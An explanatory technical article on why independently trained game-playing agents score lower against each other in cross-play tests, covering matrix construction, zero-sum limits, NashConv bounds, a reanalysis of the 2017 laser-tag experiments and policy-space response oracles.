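# Cross-play performance drops between independently trained competitive agents

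## How a cross-play test works and what a drop can mean

Cross-play tests agents that have learned a game by playing it. An experimenter runs the same training program several times, each from a different random start, and then pairs agents from different runs. These mixed pairs often score far lower than pairs that trained together, even though the game, the program and the amount of training were the same. An agent's training score can therefore be a poor predictor of its score against an agent it did not train with.

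Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, built tables of such pairings at DeepMind and introduced the term joint-policy correlation for the way a pair's score depends on having trained together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, called the same procedure cross-play and applied it to a cooperative card game. Much of the later work has also studied cooperation. Results from competitive games are harder to interpret because, when one player's loss is the other's gain, a drop for one is a rise for the other, and the average over both may not change.

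### Policies, training runs and self-play

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions from what it observes. It is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers. Reinforcement learning adjusts those numbers by trial and error. The agent plays and collects reward, and the training program makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. One complete execution of this program is a training run. Chance affects a run at many points, including the network's initial numbers and the actions the agent tries, and a single number called the random seed normally determines all of these random choices. Two runs that differ only in their seeds share no experience, but their design gives neither an advantage.

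In self-play, the agent's training opponent comes from the same run. It can be a copy of the agent, an older version of it, or a second policy that learns alongside it. If the game is symmetric, one policy can play both sides. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the usual method, which is to swap the two players' parts of the input so that the same network can act for either side. If the roles differ, as with a kicker and a goalkeeper, the run trains a separate policy for each role.

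The simplest way to train two policies at once is to make them independent learners, each of which treats the other as part of its environment. Lanctot and colleagues point to two problems with this. The environment keeps changing as the other policy learns, so many learning algorithms are no longer guaranteed to converge. Each policy can also over-fit to the other, learning what works against that particular opponent's behavior. Cross-play is meant to detect this mutual fitting, which is called co-adaptation.

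### Building the matrix

Suppose that in a penalty kick the kicker shoots left or right and the keeper dives left or right, both from the kicker's point of view. A shot scores 20% of the time if the keeper dives to the side of the shot and 90% of the time otherwise. An experimenter trains a kicker and a keeper together in each of two separate runs. In run 1 both learn to always go left, and in run 2 both learn to always go right.

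The experimenter now freezes all four policies, so that no more learning takes place. Without this step the scores would mix two things, how well a policy does against a stranger and how fast it learns to deal with one. Freezing is also realistic: Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, note that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then fix its weights before use. (A frozen policy with a memory of earlier moves can still react to its opponent during a game. It just cannot change the rule by which it reacts.)

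Then every kicker plays every keeper. The results go into a cross-play matrix, with one row for each run's kicker and one column for each run's keeper. A miss counts as a save.

| | Keeper from run 1 (dives left) | Keeper from run 2 (dives right) |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker from run 1 (shoots left) | 20% scored, 80% saved | 90% scored, 10% saved |
| Kicker from run 2 (shoots right) | 90% scored, 10% saved | 20% scored, 80% saved |

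The diagonal cells, top left and bottom right, show the pairs that trained together, and the other two show the pairs that didn't. Keepers save 80% of shots from kickers they trained with but only 10% from the others, a drop of 70 percentage points. Kickers' scoring rate rises by the same amount.

Real matrices are larger, and their cells are estimates. Hu and colleagues trained twelve policies with each method and played 10,000 games for each pairing, which gives twelve diagonal cells and 132 others. The test compares the mean of the diagonal cells with the mean of the others. Some researchers report the plain difference, while Lanctot and colleagues divide it by the diagonal mean to get a proportional loss. With more players, the matrix becomes an array with one dimension per player, and in their general version of the method each player has its own array. Five training runs of a four-player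 game give 5⁴ = 625 combinations, of which only five consist of policies that all trained together. Because a swap may hurt one role and help another, Lanctot and colleagues advise reporting the loss separately for each player.

The test compares the diagonal and off-diagonal means of the whole matrix because one agent's cross-play results can be misleading when runs differ in strength. A keeper from a good run may concede more in cross-play only because the kickers from other runs are better than the one it trained against. In the full matrix, each policy appears once on the diagonal, and all policies appear equally often off it. If each cell's score were just the row policy's strength plus a contribution from the column policy, the two means would be equal however uneven the runs were. A gap between them therefore has to come from the way particular policies combine.

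A drop can still have causes other than co-adaptation, because players' skills may not combine additively. For example, suppose a pair's score on a shared task is 10 times the product of the two players' skills, and both players in run 1 have skill 1 while both in run 2 have skill 0.5. The diagonal cells are 10 and 2.5, with a mean of 6.25, and the mixed pairs score 5 each. This 20% drop comes entirely from the difference in skill between the runs, even though no player has adapted to its partner's habits.

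A few weak training runs can also lower the cross-play average. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, trained eleven usable versions of a program for a cooperative card game with eight seeds each, and in one version three of the eight seeds gave noticeably weaker policies. If every policy plays every other, those three appear in a large share of the mixed pairs and pull the average down. The scores in the cross-play table are also not independent, since each policy fills a whole row or column. Wolski and colleagues therefore estimate their error margins from pairings in which each seed appears only once, a method from Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*. They also found that cross-play scores tend to bunch around several separate values, as one would expect if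 runs fall into a few families of compatible habits, so a handful of seeds can miss a family altogether. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, had already warned that the average could differ greatly from one group of trained agents to the next. All of this evidence comes from cooperative games, but policies share rows and columns in the same way in competitive ones, where even ten thousand games per cell don't make up for having only four runs.

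### How the payoff rules limit the reading

A game is zero-sum if one player's gain always equals the other's loss. Kandasamy's lecture notes, *Two Player Zero Sum Games*, use a slightly wider definition, in which the two payoffs always add up to the same total. Subtracting a constant turns such a game into one whose total is zero. Penalty kicks fit this wider definition, since each kick is either a goal or a save, so a drop for one role is always an equal gain for the other. Adding the two players' scores, as Lanctot and colleagues did in laser tag, would hide the effect, because every cell would contain 100%. Proportional changes are also misleading here, because the keepers lose 87.5% of their diagonal score and the kickers gain 350% of theirs, although both figures describe the same 70 points.

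Whether a role's performance rises or falls in cross-play depends on which role was winning when training stopped. If each run had stopped just after the kicker found the open side, the kickers' performance would have dropped instead.

Symmetric zero-sum games with one policy per run are more awkward still, as the average cannot drop at all. If policy A beats policy B in 70% of games (counting a draw as half a win), B beats A in 30%. Each cell off the diagonal has a mirror image across it, the two add up to 100%, and so the off-diagonal mean is 50% by arithmetic. So is the diagonal mean, because there a policy meets its own copy. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) works with a table of this kind, an antisymmetric matrix, in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image. (The arithmetic does not apply if a run trains a separate policy for each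 seat, since the two mirror cells then involve four different policies.)

Agents can still over-fit in such a game, but the mean doesn't reveal it. For example, three runs of rock-paper-scissors might settle on always rock, always paper and always scissors. Every cell off the diagonal is then 0% or 100%, and the mean is 50%. Three runs that all learned to mix the moves evenly have the same mean, but every cell is 50%. The spread of the cells distinguishes these two cases, but it is not enough by itself, since a strong, a middling and a weak chess program would also produce lopsided results. Differences in strength alone cannot produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

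Another option is to test the agents against outside opponents that none of the runs trained with. How much this reveals depends on the opponents. A kicker who picks sides by coin toss is a good player but cannot expose a keeper's habit of always diving left, because that keeper saves 45% of shots, the same as every other keeper who dives left or right.

The most thorough method is to freeze a policy and train a new opponent against it alone. This opponent approximates the best response, the policy that scores highest against the frozen one. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) used both methods, and turned to trained best responses because results between policies in many zero-sum games do not follow a single ranking. One curve required training 27 new opponents, one for each of nine training stages in each of three runs.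 Each opponent needed 200 million samples of play in a simple pursuit game or 400 million in simulated football. Even then, the result is only a lower limit on what a perfect opponent could achieve, since the new opponent's training may fall short.

When the players' scores don't have to add up to a constant, swapping opponents can lower both scores. MacQueen and Wright (2023) give a simple example in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*. Two players each choose *a* or *b*, and each gets 1 if they match and 0 if not. If one training run learns *a* and another learns *b*, players from different runs both get 0 when paired. Both scores can also fall in competitive games such as laser tag, where a player earns a point for tagging an opponent but the opponent doesn't lose one.

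Cross-play drops can be very large in cooperative games, where the payoff rules don't limit them. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's hands but not their own and try to reach a joint score of 25, Hu and colleagues found that agents trained with a leading method of the time averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 in cross-play. The agents had developed private codes. One used a hint about a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

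The gap depends on the training method as much as on the game. Forkel and colleagues trained Hanabi agents with an ordinary algorithm and varied the bonus it gives for keeping actions random during learning. With a small bonus, two-player teams scored 24.51 with their own partners and 15.45 with partners from other training runs; with a bonus five times as large, the scores were 24.48 and 24.45. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026), Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues asked language models to write policies as program code, testing them only against themselves. On one layout of a cooperative cooking game, policies from ordinary self-play averaged 154 with their own partners and −55 across runs, while policies written by GPT-6 Astra averaged 138 and 137. Chirra and colleagues call a high score between runs necessary but not sufficient for coordination with strangers,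 since runs of one program may share a convention that nobody else uses, and the same caution applies to competition.

### Why equilibrium policies would show no drop

In a two-player zero-sum game, cross-play results can be judged against a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. At equilibrium in the penalty game, both players choose each side half the time. A kicker who does so scores (20% + 90%)/2 = 55% of the time whichever way the keeper goes, and a keeper who does so concedes 55% of the time whichever way the kicker shoots. This 55% scoring rate is the value of the game.

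A game may have many equilibria, and different runs may find different ones. In two-player zero-sum games this does no harm, because equilibria are interchangeable: a policy from one is in equilibrium with the opposing policy from any other. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Zero Sum Games*, prove this by way of the payoff that each player can guarantee, but there is also a direct argument. Write u(x, y) for the first player's payoff when the first player uses policy x and the second uses y. The first player wants u to be high and the second wants it to be low. Let (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) both be equilibria. Then:

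- u(x₂, y₁) ≤ u(x₁, y₁), because x₁ is a best response to y₁;
- u(x₁, y₁) ≤ u(x₁, y₂), because y₁ is a best response to x₁;
- u(x₁, y₂) ≤ u(x₂, y₂), because x₂ is a best response to y₂;
- u(x₂, y₂) ≤ u(x₂, y₁), because y₂ is a best response to x₂.

The chain of inequalities starts and ends with the same payoff, so all four payoffs are equal. This means x₁ does as well against y₂ as x₂ does. Since x₂ is a best response to y₂, x₁ is too. By the same reasoning, y₂ is a best response to x₁, so the pair (x₁, y₂) is an equilibrium. If every run had found an equilibrium, every cell of the matrix would equal the value of the game and there would be no drop.

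The argument requires the game to be both two-player and zero-sum. The matching game above has two players but is not zero-sum, and pairing one player's strategy from (*a*, *a*) with the other's from (*b*, *b*) does not give an equilibrium. With three players, the argument can fail even if the payoffs always add up to the same amount. MacQueen and Wright describe such a game, in which players 1 and 2 can attack each other or attack player 0, who can defend or relax. If 1 and 2 attack each other, player 0 loses nothing by relaxing, and no player gains by changing strategy alone. But if two newcomers replace 1 and 2 and both attack player 0, player 0 loses heavily even though it played an equilibrium policy.

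So a drop between runs of a two-player zero-sum game means that at least some of the runs did not reach equilibrium. Hu and colleagues note that self-play finds an equilibrium if it converges, but often it does not converge. According to Murphy, self-play provably converges in zero-sum games of perfect information, such as chess, but can cycle when players hide information from each other, as in poker. In the penalty game, the kicker shoots left until the keeper learns to dive left, then the kicker learns to shoot right, the keeper follows, and the kicker goes back to the left. At any given moment both policies are nearly predictable, although the equilibrium requires them to be unpredictable. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) reports that self-play agents cycled in Lava World, a small test game where one side hides goals and has to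 randomise over them, and that their strategies were almost deterministic for most of training. The two runs in the penalty example are snapshots of such a cycle, taken just after the keeper had adapted to the kicker.

### From a drop to a distance from equilibrium

The size of the drop carries information as well. NashConv measures how far a set of policies is from equilibrium. It asks, for each player separately, how much that player could gain by switching to a best response while everyone else stays put, and adds up the answers. At an equilibrium it is zero. In a two-player zero-sum game,

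NashConv(x, y) = [max u(x′, y) − u(x, y)] + [u(x, y) − min u(x, y′)],

where the maximum runs over all policies x′ of the first player and the minimum over all policies y′ of the second. Neither bracket can be negative, since a player always has the option of not switching.

Suppose the kicker from run 2 replaces the kicker in the pair from run 1, raising the kicker's score by g and lowering the keeper's by g. The maximum in the first bracket is taken over a set of policies that includes the new kicker, so the best possible kicker against this keeper gains at least g. The first bracket is therefore at least g, and so is the NashConv of the original pair. The same reasoning applies to replacing the keeper, with the roles reversed.

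The result also holds for averages. If keepers score g lower on average against opponents from other training runs than against the opponents they trained with, then the average NashConv of the co-trained pairs is at least g, apart from sampling error. As a check, pairs whose NashConv is at most 0.02 cannot show a mean drop of more than two percentage points in either role.

In the penalty example, the observed change of 0.7 equals the bound. When the keeper always dives left, the kicker can raise its scoring rate from 20% to 90% by switching sides, a gain of 0.7. The keeper already dives to the side where the kicker shoots, so it can't do better by changing. NashConv is therefore 0.7 for each co-trained pair.

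NashConv is computed for a pair of agents, so it doesn't show which one is at fault. For example, a keeper who picks sides evenly and cannot be improved on might be trained alongside a kicker who also picks sides evenly but hits the ball weakly, scoring 10% of the time when the keeper guesses right and 60% otherwise. That kicker scores 35% overall. Against a new kicker who picks sides evenly and shoots properly, the keeper concedes 55%. The keeper's score has dropped by 20 points and the old pair's NashConv is 0.2, but both are due entirely to the old kicker's weak shooting.

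The bound also requires a zero-sum game, because the argument uses the replacement opponent's gain, which we can infer from the other player's loss only if the game is zero-sum. In the matching game, a player loses the full point after a swap, but the replacement loses as well, and the original pair has a NashConv of zero.

A high NashConv need not produce a drop. One reason is that separate runs may learn the same bad habit. If both runs had ended with the kicker and the keeper going left, all four cells of the matrix would show 20% of kicks scored. There would be no drop, but NashConv would still be 0.7 for each pair. Programs that share code, rewards and network design have many opportunities to develop the same weaknesses.

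Changes can also cancel in the average. Suppose four runs stop at the four successive stages of the cycle: both left; kicker right and keeper left; both right; kicker left and keeper right. On the diagonal, the kickers score 20%, 90%, 20% and 90%. Of the twelve cells off the diagonal, six are 20% and six are 90%, so the mean is 55% both on and off the diagonal. Neither role shows an average drop, although all four pairs have a NashConv of 0.7, and the problem is visible only in the spread of the cells.

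The cross-play matrix includes only the opponents that the runs happened to produce, so it cannot reveal a weakness that none of them can exploit. MacQueen and Wright define a worst-case measure, vulnerability, as a player's score with its original opponents minus its lowest score against any opponents from a chosen set. If the set contains everything that self-play might produce, vulnerability is like the cross-play drop, but with the worst unfamiliar opponent in place of the average one. If the set contains every possible policy, then in a two-player zero-sum game the two players' vulnerabilities add up to exactly NashConv. How much a cross-play test can find depends on how many of all possible policies its runs cover, and five or ten runs of one program may cover very little.

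### Fitted to a partner, short of skill, or beatable

People have read low cross-play scores as evidence for three different claims, which call for different evidence.

The first thing a drop can mean is that a policy is fitted to its training partner, so it does well because of that partner's particular habits and worse without them. A gap between the diagonal and the other cells is direct evidence of this, subject to the cautions about uneven runs. The penalty keepers are a pure example, since each responds ideally to its own kicker but terribly to the other.

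An agent can lack general skill without showing a cross-play drop. The weak kicker who picks sides evenly scores 35% against its own keeper and 35% against any other, because it isn't fitted to any particular keeper. Detecting this weakness requires scores against opponents of known strength, or at least against a wide range of opponents. Lack of skill is harder to separate from overfitting to a partner in games with many situations, where a policy may be competent only in the positions that its usual partner leads it into. A low score against a stranger could then mean that the policy relies on the partner's habits or that it never practised against what the stranger does, and the matrix alone isn't enough to tell which.

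The third claim is that a purpose-trained opponent can beat the policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, this is the easiest of the three to establish. If any opponent holds the policy below the value of the game, the policy is beatable, whether the cause is fitting or plain weakness. But a policy can be beatable without having either fault in any ordinary sense, because a search aimed at one frozen opponent may find a weakness that normal play never exposes. Gleave and colleagues make this distinction explicitly. They cite the earlier finding that agents can be tightly coupled to their training partners, but argue that their own agents are not, since those agents beat a range of opponents and still lose to ones trained specifically against them.

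## The 2017 laser-tag experiments

Lanctot and colleagues' main evidence for joint-policy correlation came from laser tag, a small game in which two agents move on a grid and shoot light beams at each other. Pairs of agents from the same training run scored far more points than pairs from different runs, and the gap was wider on larger maps. But the score adds both players' points together, so it is hard to say what the drop means for a competitive game.

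### The game and the agents

At each time step an agent can turn left or right, move forward or backward, step to either side, stay still, or fire. Two further actions combine a forward move with a turn. Both agents act at once, and the program randomises the order in which their actions take effect. Firing sends a beam of unlimited range in the direction the agent faces. If an agent's beam touches its opponent twice, the opponent immediately jumps to a spawn point, one of several fixed cells where agents appear, and the shooter scores one point. The tagged agent loses no points. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

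Each agent sees a rectangle of the map that reaches 17 cells ahead, 10 to either side and only 2 behind. In the plans that Lanctot and colleagues printed, the smallest map, small2, is 7 cells by 7, small3 is 14 by 7, and small4 is 20 by 12. On small2 an agent sees everything except what lies more than two cells behind it. If an agent were equally likely to stand in any cell and face any of the four directions, on average about 20% of small2 would lie outside its view, compared with 29% of small3 and 43% of small4.

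The agents learned with Reactor, an algorithm that had achieved leading results on Atari video games. Each agent had its own neural network with a small memory of earlier steps, and the two trained together as independent learners. Lanctot and colleagues saw similar effects with DQN, an older and widely used algorithm, so the drop does not seem specific to Reactor.

### The measured losses

Lanctot and colleagues trained the agents in runs that differed only in their random seeds and played 100 episodes for each pairing. Each cell of the resulting matrix is the average, over those episodes, of the two players' points added together. From the matrix they computed the average proportional loss,

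R₋ = (D̄ − Ō) / D̄,

where D̄ is the mean of the diagonal cells and Ō is the mean of the others. On small2, the pairs that trained together averaged 30.44 points and the mixed pairs 20.03, so the loss is (30.44 − 20.03)/30.44, or 34.2%.

The 2017 experiments also included the same test on two control games with laser tag's movement rules but no tagging. In gathering, agents collect apples for a point each, and the apples grow back at a fixed rate. In pathfind, each agent has a destination, and each gets a point once both have arrived.

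| Game and map | Trained together (D̄) | Trained apart (Ō) | Printed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering, field | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind, merge | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

The small3 row contains a mistake. It lists a loss of 62.5%, but its two means give (23.06 − 9.06)/23.06 = 60.7%, and the difference is too large to come from rounding. For a 62.5% loss, the mixed pairs would have to average about 8.65 instead of 9.06. Lanctot and colleagues printed the same three numbers in the conference paper and in the longer technical report. Neither version includes the small3 matrix, so readers cannot recompute the means.

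The printed small3 figure may be the average of five separate losses, one for each run's first player. This method gives 34.2% on small2 and 71.6% on small4, close enough to the printed figures that those maps do little to rule it out. But an error in the small3 row is more likely, because the paper's formula uses the ratio of the means and the row has a second mismatch, in the figures for agents trained against a mixture of opponents. The published means for small3 give a loss of 60.7%. Both this and the printed figure lie between the losses on the other two maps, so the order of the maps doesn't change.

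The table also lists average pathfind scores above 100, although the total can never exceed 2 if an episode ends when both agents arrive and each then gets one point. The program may have counted many rounds in each 1,000-step episode, or used a different reward scale. Multiplying every score by the same number would not change the 2.2% loss.

### Five runs, and large differences between pairs

Lanctot and colleagues wrote the number of runs only as a symbol in their text, but the two matrices they printed each have five rows and five columns. Each loss on those two maps therefore compares five pairs that trained together with twenty that did not. Here is the matrix for small2, with the runs numbered from 0 as in the original and the diagonal in bold:

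| Small2 | Player 2, run 0 | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, run 0 | **30.7** | 30.9 | 23.9 | 3.7 | 9.2 |
| Player 1, run 1 | 29.9 | **30.8** | 17.8 | 11.0 | 15.5 |
| Player 1, run 2 | 14.6 | 12.9 | **30.3** | 7.3 | 23.8 |
| Player 1, run 3 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 27.6 | **30.6** | 26.2 |
| Player 1, run 4 | 25.1 | 27.3 | 29.6 | 5.3 | **29.8** |

Lanctot and colleagues wrote of this matrix that an independently trained policy "could expect to lose 34.2% of its reward" when paired with another such policy, but few pairs lost close to that share. Nine of the twenty mixed pairs scored above 25, and one of them, at 31.7, beat every pair that had trained together. The lowest-scoring pair, the first player from run 0 and the second player from run 3, scored 3.7.

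One policy, the second player from run 3, accounts for nearly half of the total drop. It scored 30.6 with its own partner but averaged 6.8 with partners from the other four runs. The remaining sixteen mixed pairs averaged 23.3. Its own partner, the first player from run 3, was the easiest policy to pair, averaging 28.2 with partners from other runs. Two policies from the same run can therefore differ greatly in how well they fit other partners, even though both players have the same rules and goal.

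On small4 the scores fell almost everywhere:

| Small4 | Player 2, run 0 | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, run 0 | **23.0** | 2.9 | 18.5 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Player 1, run 1 | 12.2 | **18.2** | 11.3 | 0.8 | 8.2 |
| Player 1, run 2 | 18.2 | 2.3 | **20.0** | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Player 1, run 3 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 | **20.5** | 4.7 |
| Player 1, run 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 3.9 | **19.2** |

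The exceptions are runs 0 and 2. Their players scored 18.5 and 18.2 when mixed, close to the 23.0 and 20.0 they scored with their own partners. The two runs also got similar scores with players from other runs. For example, the first player from run 1 scored 12.2 with one run's second player and 11.3 with the other's, and the first player from run 4 scored 0.5 and 0.6. The two runs apparently learned similar ways of playing despite sharing no experience. Excluding their two mixed pairs would raise the measured loss to about 79%, since the other eighteen pairs average 4.3.

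Five runs are too few to say how often that happens. The difference between the two maps is more robust. With any one run left out, the loss is between 29% and 39% on small2 and between 63% and 79% on small4. Chance variation within a cell matters less, because if tags came at random moments, an average of 30 per episode over 100 episodes would have a standard error of only about half a point.

Uneven runs are also unlikely to explain the drop, though they can cause one when players' skills multiply. The five co-trained pairs on small2 scored almost the same, between 29.8 and 30.8. If each pair's score is the product of its players' skills, and that product is c for every co-trained pair, swapping partners between two runs gives scores of c·r and c/r for some positive r, which average at least c. Multiplying skills would therefore produce no drop on small2, and might produce a rise.

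### Why the loss was larger on larger maps

Lanctot and colleagues attributed the losses to over-fitting, and wrote that the problem grows as the maps get larger and the agents see less of them. This is plausible, because an agent that cannot see its opponent has to guess the opponent's position instead of responding to its actions. During training, the best guess comes from the habits of one particular partner, and a new opponent may not share those habits.

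The three maps can't test this explanation properly because they differ in several ways at once. Small3 has twice the area of small2, but it also has scattered walls and irregularly placed spawn points, while small2 has a symmetrical cluster of walls in the middle and a spawn point in each corner. Small3 and small4 are somewhat easier to compare, since the top-left part of small4 repeats the walls of small3 exactly. But small4 has nearly two and a half times the area, and seven spawn points instead of four, so an agent that has just scored has more places to search for its opponent, whatever the size of its field of view.

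Distance could also matter because players on a large map have to find each other before either can score. They may learn to do this by returning to certain places. A larger map has more possible places, so two runs are less likely to settle on the same ones. This would increase the cross-play performance drop even if both agents could see the whole map.

The loss doesn't closely track visibility either. Its largest increase, from 34.2% to 60.7%, comes between small2 and small3, where the average hidden share of the map rises by only about nine percentage points. Between small3 and small4, the hidden share rises by about fourteen percentage points and the loss by eleven. The drop in points per episode hardly changes between those two maps, from 14.0 to 14.4. The percentage rises mainly because co-trained pairs also score less on small4, so a similar drop is a larger share of their score.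 Three maps are also too few to establish a trend. A direct test would vary only the agents' view on small4, then only the number of spawn points.

A large map and a limited view are evidently not enough to cause a drop. The gathering game is played on an open field about 40 cells wide and 20 high, larger than any of the laser-tag maps, and its agents see no farther than those in laser tag. Yet the loss was only 0.3%.

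Lanctot and colleagues suggested that the control games showed no problem "presumably because coordination is not required and the policies are independent". In gathering, agents compete for apples, but each can do well by going to where apples grow, whoever else is playing. Pathfind is more informative because neither agent is rewarded until both reach their destinations, and their routes share some passages. Even so, each agent's best plan is mostly to reach its own destination quickly. A large drop therefore requires that an agent's best action depend on the other player's habits, in addition to its rewards depending on that player.

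That condition covers both cooperation and combat, and the controls cannot separate the two. A player has to know where the other player will go, whether to meet a partner or to shoot an opponent.

### Weaker fighters or mismatched habits

Half of each cell's total is the average of the two players' scores, so Lanctot and colleagues were right that policies on small2 lose 34.2% of their reward in cross-play, averaged over both players. But every point one player scores is also a tag the other suffers, so the average policy was tagged 34.2% less often by opponents it had not trained with. If the aim were to avoid being tagged, the agents would therefore look better in cross-play than in training.

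The total in each cell also doesn't show how the two players divided the points. Suppose two agents score 15 points each when they train together, and a mixed pair scores 20 in total. The mixed pair might split the points 10 to 10, so that both players lose a third of their score, or 19 to 1, so that one player scores more than it did in training and the other loses almost everything.

One possible explanation for the drop is that each agent specialized in fighting its usual opponent. It learned to aim where that opponent tends to run and to move in ways that opponent handles badly, and these habits fail against an unfamiliar agent. If so, the drop reflects a weakness in the agents as competitors, and an opponent trained against a wide range of agents should beat them.

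The agents may instead have learned to trade tags. Since the victim of a tag loses no points, both players can score heavily if they keep meeting. A pair might settle into a routine where each returns to the same part of the map after a tag and soon has another chance to fire. They don't need to agree on this, because if one player keeps going to a spot where it often finds its opponent, the other has a reason to go there too. Agents from different training runs may go to different spots and seldom meet, however well they shoot.

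This would resemble the clash of private codes in Hanabi. *High entropy leads to symmetry equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) contains a game much like the matching game, but with a safe third action. Both players get 2 if they both choose the first action or both choose the second, −2 if they choose one each, and 1 if either chooses the third. Training can end on either of the first two actions. If half the mixed pairs then choose different actions, the mixed pairs average 0, less than the 1 they would get from the third action. Laser tag is not fully cooperative, since each player collects its own points, but a shared meeting place could work the same way.

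Lanctot and colleagues' wording is closer to this second reading. They described the setting as mixed cooperative and competitive, called their gridworlds coordination games, and labelled their example videos "coordination" for pairs that trained together and "miscoordination" for mixed pairs. One anonymous conference reviewer, however, treated the work as a study of two-player competitive games and complained that it had no collaborative ones. None of the three published reviews mentioned the summing of the two scores.

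In the small4 matrix, four of the mixed pairs averaged less than one point per 1,000-step episode. For example, the original pairs from runs 0 and 4 scored 23.0 and 19.2, but the same four policies scored 0.6 and 0.5 after swapping partners. However the points were divided, none of the four scored more than 0.6 per episode with its new partner. Both players in each mixed pair had almost stopped scoring, so a strong player was not taking advantage of a weak one.

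This result could come from agents that rarely meet, or from agents that meet often but rarely fire or hit. The first seems more likely on the largest map, where agents have more ground to search. Runs 0 and 2 are nearly interchangeable, which also fits with their agents having learned the same meeting places, although they could equally have learned the same style of combat. The small4 results look more like agents failing to engage each other than agents fighting less well.

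The Small2 results are harder to interpret because mixed pairs kept scoring there, and any of those pairs could have been one-sided. The second player from run 3 is the clearest example. Its low totals could mean that it is a poor player that scores nothing against unfamiliar opponents and happens to stay out of their way, or a good player that they cannot hit but that seldom hits them. The map is small and mostly visible, so it is less likely that the players failed to find each other.

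### Scoring each player separately

The general version of the measure that Lanctot and colleagues gave in an appendix would have avoided much of this ambiguity. It gives each player i a separate table Uᵢ that contains only that player's scores. For a four-player game, U₄[0][3][2][2] is the fourth player's average score when the first player comes from run 0, the second from run 3, and the third and fourth from run 2. With d runs and n players, each table has dⁿ entries. Player i's loss is

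Rᵢ = (D̄ᵢ − Ōᵢ) / D̄ᵢ,

where D̄ᵢ averages the d entries in which all players come from one run and Ōᵢ averages the other dⁿ − d. When there are too many combinations to play, Lanctot and colleagues suggest estimating Ōᵢ from a sample whose size grows only in proportion to d.

The researchers advised reporting each player's loss separately in asymmetric games, where they saw no clear way to combine the losses into one number. The laser-tag matrices show that this is also useful in symmetric games, because the two policies from one run may behave differently.

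The many-player formula has two limitations. With five runs and four players, only 120 of the 620 mixed combinations take every player from a different run. The other 500 include at least two players who trained together, so the average loss may understate the loss when all four players trained separately. The formula also divides by D̄ᵢ, so it only works when that score is positive. Lanctot and colleagues present the general form as suitable for any rewards, but a player whose average falls from −10 to −20 would get a loss of (−10 + 20)/(−10), or −100%, which looks like an improvement. The plain difference D̄ᵢ − Ōᵢ doesn't have this problem.

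For two-player laser tag, separate tables of each player's scores would test the two readings. If agents from different runs fail to meet, both players' scores should fall together, with neither gaining a large lead. If the agents are narrow fighters with different weaknesses, some mixed pairs should be lopsided, with one player scoring at least about as much as in training while the other scores little. Two narrow fighters could still miss their shots equally often, so the tables should be supplemented with counts of how often the players came within sight of each other and how often they fired, along with the share of shots that hit. Low scores would point to mismatched habits of movement if the players rarely met, and to a narrow fighting skill if they met often but aimed poorly.

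Matches against a fixed outside opponent would also test general skill. An opponent that actively hunts the agents would find them wherever they usually go, so an agent that still scored well against it could hardly be a weak fighter. It would also help to use a zero-sum version of laser tag, as later researchers did. In that version, the victim loses the point that the shooter gains, so agents cannot both gain by trading tags.

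## Training against a mixture of opponents in laser tag

To reduce the cross-play losses, Lanctot and colleagues also tried training each policy against a mixture of opponents instead of a single one. The loss fell from 34.2% to 5.5% on small2 and from 71.7% to 15.0% on small4. Most of the improvement came from mixed pairs scoring more. But the method needs a lot of computation, and in poker it left agents further from equilibrium than an earlier method did.

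### Policy-space response oracles

The general method is called policy-space response oracles (PSRO), where an oracle is any procedure that returns a best response, at least approximately. It works as follows:

1. Keep a set of frozen policies for each player. At the start, each set contains one policy that picks actions uniformly at random.
2. Play the policies against each other and record the average scores in a payoff table.
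3. From the table, compute a mixture for each player, which is a probability for every policy in that player's set.
4. For each player, train a new policy against opponents drawn from the other players' mixtures, with a fresh draw for every episode.
5. Freeze the new policies, add them to the sets, fill in the missing cells of the table and go back to step 3.

The finished agent is usually the mixture itself, so it draws one policy before each game and plays it to the end. The payoff table looks like a cross-play matrix, but all of its policies come from one run. Because the opponents in step 4 are frozen, the learner avoids the changing environment that independent learners face, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can search for a best response.

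In the penalty game, suppose both players start with a single policy, "left". The best response to a keeper who dives left is to shoot right, so the kicker adds "right", while the keeper already has its best response. In the new table, the kicker does best by always shooting right, so the keeper adds "right" too. Now both players have both policies, and the equilibrium of the table is for each player to choose each side half the time. No new policy can improve on that, so the process ends.

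Several older methods are versions of this loop with different mixtures. In the table below, K is the number of finished policies in the opponent's set. The weights are listed from the oldest policy to the newest, ending with the policy that is still learning.

| Method | Weights on the opponent's policies |
|---|---|
| Independent learning | 0, 0, …, 0, 1 |
| Iterated best response | 0, 0, …, 1, 0 |
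| Fictitious play | 1/K, 1/K, …, 1/K, 0 |
| Double oracle | a Nash equilibrium of the payoff table, then 0 |

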